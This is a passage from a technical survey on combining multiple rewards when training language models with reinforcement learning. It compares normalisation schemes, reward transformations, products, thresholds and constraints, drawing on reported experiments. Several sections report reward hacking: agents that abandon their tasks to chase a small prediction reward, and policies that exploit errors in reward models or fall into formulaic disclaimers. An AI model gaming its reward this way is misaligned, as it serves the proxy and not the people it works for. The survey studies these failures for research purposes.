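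GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can be useful when the developer cares about a small reward. It may explain why the 1.5B model learned the tool-calling format under GRPO but not when the division was removed. The correctness reward had a range of 6 points and the format reward a range of only 1, so the model may have needed groups in which correctness was constant to learn the format. But the division can give the same influence to a reward that the developer meant as a minor hint.

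### The dark room experiments

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied such a hint in AI agents. The title refers to a puzzle for theories that say the brain tries to minimise surprise: why doesn't a creature with such a brain retreat to a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens?

The agents were Qwen3 language models playing ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An agent earned 10 points for completing a task and nothing for failing. Because success was rare, Wang added a small reward for predicting the next observation. If Φ_t is the prediction's accuracy at step t, from 0 to 1, the reward at that step was λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}). Over an episode of T steps, these rewards add up to λ(Φ_T − Φ_0). At λ = 0.1 the total cannot exceed 0.1, which seems negligible next to 10.

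GRPO normalised the rewards of individual steps within groups of four attempts. Each attempt had up to 50 steps, so a group held up to 200 rewards. When all four attempts failed, these rewards differed only because of the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. Normalisation turned raw prediction rewards of about 0.1 into advantages of 5 to 9. The agent learned to seek predictable situations and so failed more often, which produced more groups in which the prediction reward dominated. Eventually it predicted perfectly, used all 50 steps and completed no tasks.

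Wang tried λ = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The amplified advantages ranged from 7.2 to 9.1 with no trend, and every run ended with a success rate of 0% or 1%. In all, eleven runs with this reward and unmodified normalisation collapsed, across models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Phasing the reward out helped only if Wang did it before the agent's performance began to fall.

The table compares ways of preventing the collapse in the 4-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from one training run tested on 140 tasks, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

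| Prediction reward | Normalisation | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No | GRPO | 42.9% |
| Yes | GRPO | 0.7% |
| Yes | GRPO, skipping groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |
| Yes | Separate for each reward, with prediction's share capped | 27.9% |
| Yes | Subtracting the mean without dividing | 52.9% |
| No | Subtracting the mean without dividing | 57.9% |

Leaving out the division prevented the collapse on ALFWorld, but the prediction reward still did not help. The same pattern appeared on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the prediction reward cut success during training from about 60% to 1% and leaving out the division restored it to 59%.

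Single runs with other algorithms point to the same cause. The agent survived under PPO and under a method that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, but it collapsed under another method that divides by each group's standard deviation.

These results conflict with the tool-calling experiment, where leaving out the division stopped the model from learning the format. The difference may depend on whether the developer needs the behavior that the small reward encourages. The format reward was for something the model had to do, but an agent could earn the prediction reward without making progress on its task.

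### Easy rewards and conditioned rewards

An easy reward can dominate training even when its weight doesn't cancel. In the mathematics experiments, both GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness temporarily fell. When Liu and colleagues halved the weight on length for DeepSeek-R1-7B, the share of over-long answers barely changed. Even at a quarter of the original weight, only 4.9% of GRPO's answers on AIME and 3.9% of GDPO's were too long, compared with 85.6% before training.

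Cancellation can't fully explain this, because GDPO applies its weights after normalising each reward. A simpler explanation is that staying under 4,000 tokens is easy to learn. Even a small but steady training signal is enough to teach it, and once the model has learned it, a lower weight makes little difference.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a *conditioned* reward, which rewards a short answer only if it is also correct. Under the original rewards, a short wrong answer and a long correct one both scored 1. Under the conditioned reward, the short wrong answer scores 0. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Before training, the model's accuracy was 68.0%, and 54.2% of its answers were too long.

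| Length reward | Weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO too long | GDPO accuracy | GDPO too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For any short answer | 1 | 68.3% | 0.9% | 68.8% | 0.2% |
| For any short answer | 0.25 | 68.8% | 2.1% | 69.3% | 1.6% |
| Only if correct | 1 | 68.3% | 10.7% | 70.4% | 4.9% |
| Only if correct | 0.25 | 70.6% | 20.2% | 71.2% | 13.8% |

Conditioning improved accuracy by 1.6 to 1.9 points in three of the four comparisons, while switching from GRPO to GDPO improved it by only 0.5 or 0.6 points in three of four. Both exceptions involved GRPO with the conditioned reward at full weight, which gained nothing. Conditioning also made the weights work as intended, since lowering them steadily increased the number of long answers.

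A conditioned reward also removes the most dangerous case of cancellation. If every answer in a group is wrong, every length reward is 0, so GRPO has no difference to amplify. If every answer is correct, GRPO still cancels the weight, but this only favours shorter correct answers.

The developer has to choose carefully which objective is the condition for rewarding the other. If harmlessness were rewarded only when a response is helpful, a safe refusal would earn nothing. The condition should be the objective the developer is least willing to give up, and the model must meet it often enough to earn the other reward at all.

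### What separate normalisation amplifies

Separate normalisation gives every reward the same spread in every group where it varies, even if it hardly varies. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which eight are correct and 15 have the right tags. The one answer with broken tags is correct. The table compares it with a wrong answer that has the right tags.

| Answer | Plain total | Correctness advantage | Format advantage | Sum of advantages |
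|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, broken tags | 1 | 0.97 | −3.75 | −2.78 |
| Wrong, good tags | 1 | −0.97 | 0.25 | −0.72 |

GRPO would treat these answers equally, but GDPO would penalize the correct one much more because its broken tags are rare in this group. Nobody chose this heavier penalty, though it may be appropriate if a program can't read an answer without its tags.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, criticise GDPO for this reason. Their method multiplies each objective's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the average reward as a fraction of its possible range and γ is usually positive. With γ = 1 and the averages above, correctness keeps half its weight and format keeps a sixteenth. The correct answer's advantage becomes 0.25 and the wrong answer's becomes −0.47. In mathematics, the method beat GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons,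 with one training run per setting. But a reward that stays far from its maximum, which can happen because it is noisy or impossible to satisfy, would keep most of its weight.

Normalisation can also amplify noise, which is why Darling, the method that rewards variety, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower limit on the error in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the limit. GRPO has this problem when the total reward hardly varies within a group. When rewards are normalised separately, the problem can arise for any reward that hardly varies, even if the total varies a great deal.

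In Wang's agents, random numbers with the same variance as the prediction reward cut success during training from 49.5% to 23.4%, although they never caused a complete collapse. Normalising the real prediction reward separately did not cause a complete collapse either, but the two runs that did this completed fewer tasks than the matching runs without that reward (27.9% against 42.9%, and 32.1% against 40.7%).

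The equal spread also means that a weight sets the value of one standard deviation within a group, rather than the value of one point of reward. Differences in harmlessness are trivial among 16 lasagne recipes but may be decisive among 16 answers about explosives. GDPO normalises the harmlessness scores in both groups to the same spread before applying the weight, so it discards the information that harmlessness matters more for the second request.

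### Tests by other researchers

Ichihara and colleagues provide the strongest independent support for separate normalisation. They trained small models to translate English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. They prove that when rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with GRPO's advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the summed reward. Readability varied more than accuracy, so GRPO gave it more weight. One Llama model began writing simple English instead of Japanese, and this output scored 0.99 out of 1 on the Japanese readability measure.

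A separate judge model compared the Llama model's Japanese translations from before and after training. It chose the later translation 35.6% of the time when the model was trained with GRPO, 42.6% with GRPO without division and 68.8% with separate normalisation. Separate normalisation also had the highest win rate in the other four combinations of model and language.

The gains in image classification were smaller. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, trained a model that reads images and text to identify types of aircraft, flowers and cars, using one reward for format and one for the right label. Normalising the two rewards separately raised accuracy by 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points in six comparisons. In image generation, *Arena-T2I Hard* reports that GDPO with a preference reward and a faithfulness reward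 improved faithfulness more than training on faithfulness alone for the same number of steps.

In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) made a direct comparison and found less benefit. They trained coding models of four sizes on seven weighted rewards, including valid syntax, passing all tests and running speed. The table shows average accuracy on four benchmarks.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
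|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO clearly outperformed GRPO only with the largest model. This may be because Hu and colleagues had already weighted rewards with similar ranges, whereas the translation rewards had very different spreads that nobody had corrected.

CorrGRPO keeps the weighted total and changes only its divisor. The variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts, so a reward with a large scale can determine GRPO's divisor almost alone. CorrGRPO uses correlations instead, which don't depend on scale. If only one reward varies in a group, the correlations sum to 1, so the divisor is about 1 and the weight λ doesn't cancel. But CorrGRPO doesn't change how responses rank within a group, so a large-scale reward can still outweigh the others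 in that ranking.

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent trained on five rewards, for answer quality, use of evidence, cost, redundancy and number of actions. Verma tried four versions of separate normalisation, but none beat an earlier agent trained on a single total in which the rewards for behaviour depended on correctness. Verma attributes this to correlations between the rewards. Thorough searches tended to produce better-supported answers but also cost more, so the separately normalised rewards partly cancelled and diluted the signal for correctness. The evidence is limited because one version crashed, another ran out of memory, and the versions differed in more than their normalisation.

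## Diminishing returns and products in place of the plain sum

In a plain sum, an extra point of reward counts the same whether a response was terrible or already excellent on that objective, so a high helpfulness score can outweigh a dangerous lapse. A developer can change this by passing each reward through a curve that flattens as the reward rises, then adding the results. Multiplying the scores has a similar effect, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a logarithm also flattens as the score rises.

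### From the average to the minimum

Power means form a family of rules that runs from the plain average to the strictest possible standard. For positive scores s_1, …, s_n, the power mean with exponent p is

M_p = ((s_1^p + … + s_n^p) / n)^(1/p).

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls to 0, it approaches the geometric mean, (s_1 · … · s_n)^(1/n), and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The table compares a lopsided response, which scores 0.9 on one objective and 0.1 on the other, with a balanced one that scores 0.4 on both.

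| Exponent p | Lopsided response | Balanced response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Minus infinity (minimum) | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Lowering p never raises the mean, and it has no effect when all the scores are equal. A small reduction can be enough to correct a ranking. In the earlier example of three responses that no weights could rank correctly, the acceptable response wins once p is below about 0.87.

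Economists use power means to measure the welfare of a group. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) note in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* that power means are the only class of welfare functions that satisfies several standard axioms, including symmetry and independence of scale. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses the average, the geometric mean and the minimum to combine the rewards of several parties with different preferences. The same formulas can combine the scores of objectives instead of people.

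The geometric mean also helps when scores have no common unit. Doubling every score on one objective multiplies every response's geometric mean by the same factor, so the same response still scores highest, as *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out. But changing the unit does make the reward stronger or weaker relative to the KL penalty.

Choosing p is a value judgement, and Kim and colleagues warn that a small change in p can produce a very different policy. They suggest training a few policies that cover the range of p, so that a decision-maker can compare outcomes instead of choosing an exponent. In a healthcare example, three policies were enough to achieve at least 60% of the best possible value at every p.

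The formula needs positive scores, but Bradley–Terry rewards can be negative. A developer therefore has to convert the rewards first, and the choice of conversion determines what counts as a low score.

### Deriving the log-sigmoid transformation

In their 2024 paper on transforming rewards, Wang and colleagues start from an explicit goal, that the response should be good on every property, and derive a conversion from it in four steps.

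1. For each prompt and each property i, choose a reference response with reward ref_i. Call a response good on property i if a judge would prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of this is σ(r_i − ref_i). The arbitrary zero of the reward scale cancels in the difference.
2. Take as the target the base model reweighted towards responses that are good on everything, π0(y) · P(y)^(1/β), where P(y) is the chance that y is good on every property. At β = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and a smaller β favours good responses more strongly.
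3. Assume that the judgements of the different properties are independent once the prompt and response are fixed. P(y) is then the product of the separate chances σ(r_i − ref_i).
4. Training on a total reward R gives π0(y) · exp(R/β) at the optimum. This equals the target if R = log P(y), which means

R = log σ(r_1 − ref_1) + log σ(r_2 − ref_2) + …

The result is still a sum, but each term is now a log-probability, as the Bayes' rule argument requires. Wang and colleagues say the task is impossible in general without the independence assumption, because separate reward models give only the probability of each property on its own. The assumption fails for the rater whose mood affects both verdicts.

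Far below the reference, log σ(z) is close to z, so the transformed reward rises almost as fast as the raw one. Far above the reference, it levels off at 0. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and a second beats it 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds in favour of the second response by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01.

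The same flattening breaks the tie in the first section's example, where the balanced response (90% and 90%) and the lopsided one (45% and 99%) had equal raw totals. Their probabilities multiply to 0.81 and 0.45, so training on the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1 and almost 400 at β = 0.1.

The transformation still allows a bad response to offset a lower score on one property with a higher score on another. If one response is 4 points below the reference on both properties, and another is 2 points below on one and 6 below on the other, both are in the nearly straight part of the curve, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of only 1.1.

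### Training for helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues tested the method with their helpfulness and harmlessness reward models, each with 220 million parameters and trained on Anthropic's comparison data. They used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weightings of the raw rewards. A response counted as a win if a larger evaluator model, not used in training, scored it above the base model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

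The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the base model, probably for two reasons. Far from the base model, training on raw rewards led to reward hacking and the win rate fell, whereas extreme scores added little to the transformed rewards. Close to the base model, there was little reward hacking to prevent, so the advantage there suggests that the transformed sum worked more like a logical "and", favoring responses that did well on every objective.

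A test without any training supports this reading. The researchers sampled up to 191 responses from the base model and kept the one with the highest combined reward. The transformed sum again did better, and the responses it selected had more equal scores on the two properties.

Combining raw rewards also made reward hacking worse than it was with one reward. The policy reached very high harmlessness scores even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. It kept its helpfulness score up by exploiting errors in the helpfulness model more than a policy trained on helpfulness alone did.

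As training on the raw harmlessness reward moved the model further from the base model, its hacked responses to different questions became similar. When the researchers sorted these responses by topic, the dominant theme was advice to talk to a therapist, doctor, lawyer or other professional. Models trained on the raw helpfulness reward tended to answer in lists. Both habits were much less common after training on transformed rewards.

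### What the reference value controls

Subtracting the reference and applying the curve work only when done together. On the helpfulness task, subtracting the reference alone changed nothing, as the formula for π* predicts. Applying the curve with a reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than using the raw reward. A fixed reference can be too strict for some prompts and too lenient for others.

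Wang and colleagues do not weight the transformed rewards, so the references determine how much each objective counts. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). If a response has a harmlessness reward of 3, one more point is worth 0.05 when the reference is 0, 0.5 when it is 3 and 0.95 when it is 6. A low reference on one objective therefore shifts training towards the other.

The researchers chose different references for different tests. They used variations of "I can't answer that" for harmlessness alone, and the 85th percentile of the base model's responses to the prompt for helpfulness alone. When they combined the two to select among sampled responses, they used the base model's median for both. When they trained on both, they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They say these choices are probably not the best ones.

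A percentile also defines "good" relative to the base model. If most of the base model's responses to a dangerous request are harmful, the median response is harmful too, yet the transformed reward starts to level off at that point. Using a canned refusal as the reference gives a firmer standard, but only for properties on which a refusal does well.

### A later test with a single reward

In a larger comparison of reward transformations, the log-sigmoid curve did less well. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with PPO on one reward for overall quality. They also proposed using the probability σ(r − ref) as the reward, without the logarithm. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model to the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for length.

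| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest rewards so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, without the logarithm | 70.8% |

The log-sigmoid transformation prevented a total breakdown but left the model slightly worse than before training. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the plain sigmoid's benefit to PPO's reward-predicting network, which learns more reliably when rewards are bounded above and below. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no such network. Part of the gain in the earlier PPO experiments may therefore have come from steadier training rather than better trade-offs, although this could not explain the gains from selecting among sampled responses.

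The experiment did not test combined objectives, and the best curve for one reward may be a poor choice for a sum. The sigmoid also levels off at the bottom, so a response that is already bad on one objective can get worse on it with almost no drop in score. If a response has a 98% chance of being good on one property and 2% on the other, its sigmoids add up to 1, while a response with 45% on both gets only 0.9. Adding plain sigmoids would therefore favour the response that neglects one property, as saturating energies do. Multiplying them favours the balanced response, which scores 0.20 against 0.02.

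### The Inada transformation

Another curve comes from economics. The Inada conditions describe a person's benefit from a good such as bread: more bread always helps, each further loaf helps less, the benefit of another loaf fades to nothing when bread is abundant, and the first crumbs are worth an enormous amount to someone who is starving. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, built a reward transformation on this idea. In the version they chose, a reward r with threshold τ becomes

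- log(1 + r − τ) if r is above τ, and
- b · (r − τ) if r is at or below τ, where b is a penalty factor.

This follows the Inada conditions only loosely, because the slope below the threshold is constant instead of growing without limit. Two very bad scores therefore trade off at a fixed rate, as they do with the log-sigmoid.

The researchers trained Gemma 2B, using copies of the same model as reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward before adding it to the raw helpfulness reward, while the baseline added both raw rewards. They tried 24 settings and picked the one with the highest average win rate on validation prompts, which had τ = 0 and b = 2. A larger Gemma model then judged responses to test prompts.

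Excluding ties, the transformed model won 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. Ties made up 55% of the harmlessness comparisons, and counting each as half a win lowers the 75% to 61%. The baseline was also weak. It had learned to end its answers, even to a question about hot dog toppings, with smiley faces, "I hope this helps!" and a disclaimer that it was not a doctor.

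Other settings gave erratic results, as the table shows. All figures are win rates against the baseline on the test prompts, without ties.

| Change to the rewards | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen transformation (τ = 0, b = 2) | 75% | 52% |
| Same, with b = 1 | 88% | 7% |
| Same, with τ = 5 | 60% | 9% |
| No flattening above the threshold, b = 2 | 65% | 60% |
| No flattening above the threshold, b = 3 | 25% | 61% |
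| 3 points added to every helpfulness reward | 75% | 52% |

Tripling the penalty for harmful responses made the model lose three quarters of the harmlessness comparisons, which is hard to explain as an effect of the transformation. The last row, from a second set of experiments that transformed helpfulness instead, is more troubling. Its settings reduce the formula to r + 3. Adding a constant doesn't change the ideal optimum, yet the trained model did exactly as well against the baseline as the model trained with the chosen transformation.

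Differences of this size can evidently arise without any change in how the objectives trade off. The constant may have disturbed early training, or the results may vary from run to run. Testing on new prompts does not rule out a lucky training run, because the researchers tested the same trained model they had selected. The results are only weak evidence that diminishing returns help.

### Multiplication against addition

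Multiplying scores to obtain a reward is different from multiplying distributions. The rewards log s_1 + log s_2 and s_1 · s_2 rank responses identically, but training on them produces different optima. With the sum of logarithms, the optimum multiplies the base model's probabilities by (s_1 · s_2)^(1/β), so a response that scores 0 on either objective gets probability 0. With the product, the factor is exp(s_1 · s_2/β), so a zero doesn't rule a response out. Such a response keeps a factor of 1, while a perfect response gets exp(1/β), an advantage of only 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 but 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1.

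Kim and Seo (2024) made a small early comparison in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, replacing the learned reward model with simple features. For open-ended questions, these were the word count divided by 100, the share of three-word sequences that were not repeats, and a measure of relevance to the question. For questions with a definite answer, they dropped the length feature and measured similarity to a reference answer instead.

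They multiplied the features so that a low value for one would lower the whole score. A 400-word ramble with no repetition and a relevance of 0.1 scores 4 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, while a focused 150-word answer with no repetition and a relevance of 0.8 scores 1.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.2. If the features are added instead, the ramble scores higher, with 5.1 against 3.3. The table shows the results of training models with each rule.

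| | Multiplied | Added |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| Average length in tokens | 165 | 199 |
| Score on other language tasks | 34.9 | 31.4 |

The difference in win rate is about eight of the benchmark's 805 prompts and could easily be chance. The shorter answers are more informative, as is the better score on other tasks, which equals the starting model's. But length, unlike the other features, had no upper limit, so giving it a smaller weight might have improved the sum just as much.

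*Self-Harmony* (2025), a paper on training language models at test time, came closer to isolating the effect of multiplication. Its reward combines solving a problem with penalties for bad format and lack of diversity. The paper compared a product of these components with a sum whose weights matched each component's influence in the product. On a set of mathematics problems, the two rewards led to similar final accuracy, and the product reached it only slightly sooner.

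The strongest evidence for replacing the sum comes from drug design. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to edit molecules. Each edit had to improve the properties that fell short of a target and leave the others almost unchanged. The table shows the share of molecules the model edited successfully, and how similar the edited molecules were to the originals on a scale from 0 to 1.

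| Training | Success | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, average of the scores | 24.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean of rescaled scores | 48.9% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, sum of advantages | 9.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum | 37.3% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, smooth minimum with rescaled scores | 47.0% | 0.59 |

The rescaling passes each property through a sigmoid that equals 0.5 at the target, with a slope that depends on how much improvement the task requires. The smooth minimum of advantages A_1, A_2, … is −log(exp(−A_1) + exp(−A_2) + …), which depends mostly on the lowest advantage. The pairs (2, −2) and (0, 0) both add up to 0, but their smooth minimums are −2.02 and −0.69.

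Training on the average made the model worse than no training at all. Under GRPO, mismatched scales could explain this, since the geometric mean is not sensitive to them. But GDPO gives every property the same spread before combining the scores, and the smooth minimum still succeeded almost four times as often as the sum, so the combining rule itself mattered.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because Gao and colleagues do not report training on a plain average of the rescaled scores. Part of the final success rate may come from the rescaling rather than the geometric mean. The task also suits rules like the geometric mean unusually well, because an edit counts as a success only if it meets every requirement.

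### OpenAI's safe completions

The best-known example of multiplying rewards is OpenAI's training of GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the problem this was meant to solve. Earlier models learned either to answer a request or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. OpenAI's o3, for example, gave detailed instructions for igniting fireworks from a distance when the request sounded technical, but refused when slightly different wording made it sound suspicious.

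The new method, safe-completion training, scores the response instead of the request. Two reward models each give a score between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h · s.

The safety score s is 1 for a response that fully complies with OpenAI's policy, 0 for a severe violation and in between for a borderline one. The helpfulness score h is high if the response does what the user asked or helps indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives.

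The formula depends on indirect helpfulness because a product is zero when either helpfulness or harmlessness is zero. A refusal with h = 0 would therefore earn the same reward as detailed instructions for a weapon. The preferences in the second section, which valued a harmless refusal at 4 and any harmful response at 0, required a separate term for safety. Multiplication alone cannot express them unless the helpfulness model gives refusals a positive score.

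A low helpfulness score for refusals can make the product more permissive than the sum. Suppose a curt refusal has h = 0.2 and s = 1, and a risky answer has h = 0.8 and s = 0.35. The product ranks the risky answer higher, 0.28 to 0.20, while the sum ranks the refusal higher, 1.20 to 1.15. How the helpfulness model scores a good refusal therefore matters as much as the choice to multiply.

In a controlled comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. They also compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5, which differed in many other ways too. Human reviewers, who did not know which model had written each response, judged answers to 2,000 real prompts related to illegal behaviour.

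| Model | Rated safe | Judged more helpful than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts gave similar results. In the controlled comparison, safe completions were safer when the user's intent was unclear and about equally safe otherwise. On malicious requests, the average helpfulness of the safe responses rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. The only decline was slightly lower safety on malicious requests for help with illegal acts.

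The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, the graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Part of the reason may be that a graded safety score penalizes small violations less than large ones, whereas a correct decision to refuse or comply earns the same reward however dangerous the details are.

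None of this shows that multiplying works better than adding, because both comparisons were with refusal training, and safe-completion training changed more than the formula. It also added example responses that give general guidance without operational details, and rewards for indirect help. Suppose a flat refusal scores h = 0.2 and s = 1, a safe completion scores 0.7 and 1, and a dangerous answer scores 1 and 0. The product and the sum both rank the safe completion highest. Training the controlled model on h + s, with the same scorers and examples, would show how much the product contributes, but Yuan and colleagues do not report such a run.

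### Hard cases for products

A product can leave a model with nothing to learn from, because it rewards success on one objective only when the response also satisfies the other. Suppose a model gets the answer right 10% of the time and the format right 10% of the time, independently, and each score is 0 or 1. Only 1% of responses have a product above 0. In 85% of groups of 16 responses, every product is 0 and GRPO makes no update. With a sum, which rewards success on either objective, all 16 totals are equal in only 3% of groups.

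Replacing zeros with a small positive number restores the signal. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a paper on ranking the items in a recommendation list, does this before taking a weighted geometric mean, and notes that the mean does not guarantee improvement on every objective. The method also rescales each objective so that the worst list in a group gets 0 and the best gets 1. This rescaling would be risky for safety, because among 16 harmless lasagne recipes, the one with the lowest harmlessness score would be nearly vetoed, however trivial its fault.

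As with the product of quality and diversity, the result also depends on where each scale has its zero. Suppose one response scores 2 and 9, and another scores 4 and 5. The products are 18 and 20, so the more balanced response wins. If the developer adds 10 to every score, the products become 228 and 210, and the lopsided response wins. The reason is that

(s_1 + c)(s_2 + c) = c² + c(s_1 + s_2) + s_1 · s_2,

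so for a large constant c the product ranks responses almost exactly as the sum does. With negative scores the problem is worse, because two rewards of −3 multiply to 9. Raw Bradley–Terry rewards are therefore unsuitable for multiplication. Converting each one to the probability of beating a reference fixes its zero, although the developer still has to choose the reference.

Many good scores can multiply to a poor one. A response that scores 0.9 on each of ten objectives has a product of 0.35, which is lower than the 0.4 for a response that scores 1 on nine of them and 0.4 on the last. Taking the tenth root brings the two results closer, to 0.90 and 0.91, but doesn't change their order. If the scores are chances of passing ten independent tests, this order is correct, because the first response passes all ten only 35% of the time. If 0.9 means "very good" and 0.4 means "unacceptable", the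 order is wrong, and ranking the responses by their lowest score would correct it. The independence assumption matters more with every added objective. If the ten tests were perfectly correlated, the first response would pass all of them 90% of the time.

A product also lets a faulty scorer veto good responses. Suppose each of ten scorers wrongly gives a zero to 5% of good responses, and their errors are independent. The product then rejects about 40% of good responses, whereas each error lowers an average by only a tenth of a point. If the errors follow a pattern, training would teach the model to avoid whatever triggers them. For example, a format checker that fails on every accented letter would push the model away from entire languages that use them.

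Rewards that are mistakenly high do less damage here than in a plain sum. In the earlier example, nonsense with rewards of 20 and −5 beat a good response with rewards of 3 and 3. With reference values of 0, the log-sigmoid transformation gives the nonsense a total of −5.0 and the good response −0.1, so the good response wins. A developer can therefore more safely let a scorer veto responses when its low scores are dependable, as with a test of whether code runs, than when they are noisy, as with a judgement of tone.

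## Thresholds, constraints and joint judgement

A developer may want safety to matter a great deal up to some standard and hardly at all beyond it. A plain sum cannot express this, and curved rewards reduce the importance of safety only gradually. Meta used a more abrupt method in 2023 to train its assistant Llama 2-Chat. It had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but used only one of the two scores for each response.

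### Switching between scores

Meta's technical report, *Llama 2* (2023), gives the rule. Let R_h be the helpfulness score and R_s the safety score, both between 0 and 1. Some prompts carry a tag because they might elicit an unsafe response. The reward is

- R_s if the prompt has a tag or R_s is below 0.15, and
- R_h otherwise.

Meta then converts the chosen score R to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), and rescales the results. The table shows the log-odds of five possible responses to an untagged prompt.

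| Safety | Helpfulness | Score used | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.90 | Safety | −1.82 |
| 0.16 | 0.90 | Helpfulness | 2.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | Helpfulness | 2.20 |
| 0.14 | 0.05 | Safety | −1.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | Helpfulness | −2.94 |

For a helpful response, raising safety from 0.14 to 0.16 adds 4 points, but raising it from 0.16 to 0.99 adds nothing. In the last two rows, a safe but useless response scores lower than one that narrowly fails the safety test, because the rule compares helpfulness and safety scores as if they had the same unit. A developer could fix this by ranking every response that fails the safety test below every response that passes it.

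The rule correctly ranks the three responses, which no set of weights could do. With a safety threshold of 0.4, response A gets its safety score of 0, response B gets its helpfulness score of 0, and the acceptable response C gets 0.45.

This method depends on the scorer being accurate near the threshold. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low. Without a tag on the prompt, the other 45% would earn a reward for helpfulness alone, so the method relies heavily on the tags. On tagged prompts, helpfulness has no direct effect on the reward, although Meta included 10% helpfulness data in the safety model's training and found that this made the model better at choosing between two safe responses.

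Meta used this reward only in its last rounds of training, after several rounds of fine-tuning on the best-scoring responses, so the finished model's performance is weak evidence of how well the switching rule works.

### Constraints as adjustable weights

A developer can also set a limit on harm and ask for the most helpful model within it. Let C(x, y) be the cost of a response, which is higher for more harmful responses. Constrained training maximises

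J_R(π) = average of R under π − β · KL(π‖π0), subject to the average of C under π being at most d.

The usual method adds a penalty for breaking the limit, with an adjustable multiplier λ ≥ 0:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (average of C − d).

Training then alternates between two steps:

1. Update the model to raise L at the current λ.
2. Raise λ if the average cost is above d, and lower it, though never below zero, if the average cost is below d.

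At any fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the first step maximises the average of R − λC minus the KL penalty. This is again a weighted sum, and its optimum is proportional to π0 · exp((R − λC)/β). The constraint helps because the developer chooses a limit and the algorithm finds the weight.

In the wasps' nest example with β = 1, suppose the reckless response has a cost of 1, the others have a cost of 0, and d is 0.05, so at most 5% of responses may be reckless. Training on helpfulness alone makes 86% of them reckless. Constrained training raises the multiplier λ to about 4.8, where 5% of responses are reckless, 88% are careful and 7% are refusals. If a new helpfulness model doubled every reward, a fixed weight of 4.8 would let the reckless share rise to 13%, whereas constrained training would raise λ to 5.9 and hold the share at 5%. The mismatched units that cause neglect in a plain sum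 matter much less here, because the limit applies to only one objective.

### What an average limit permits

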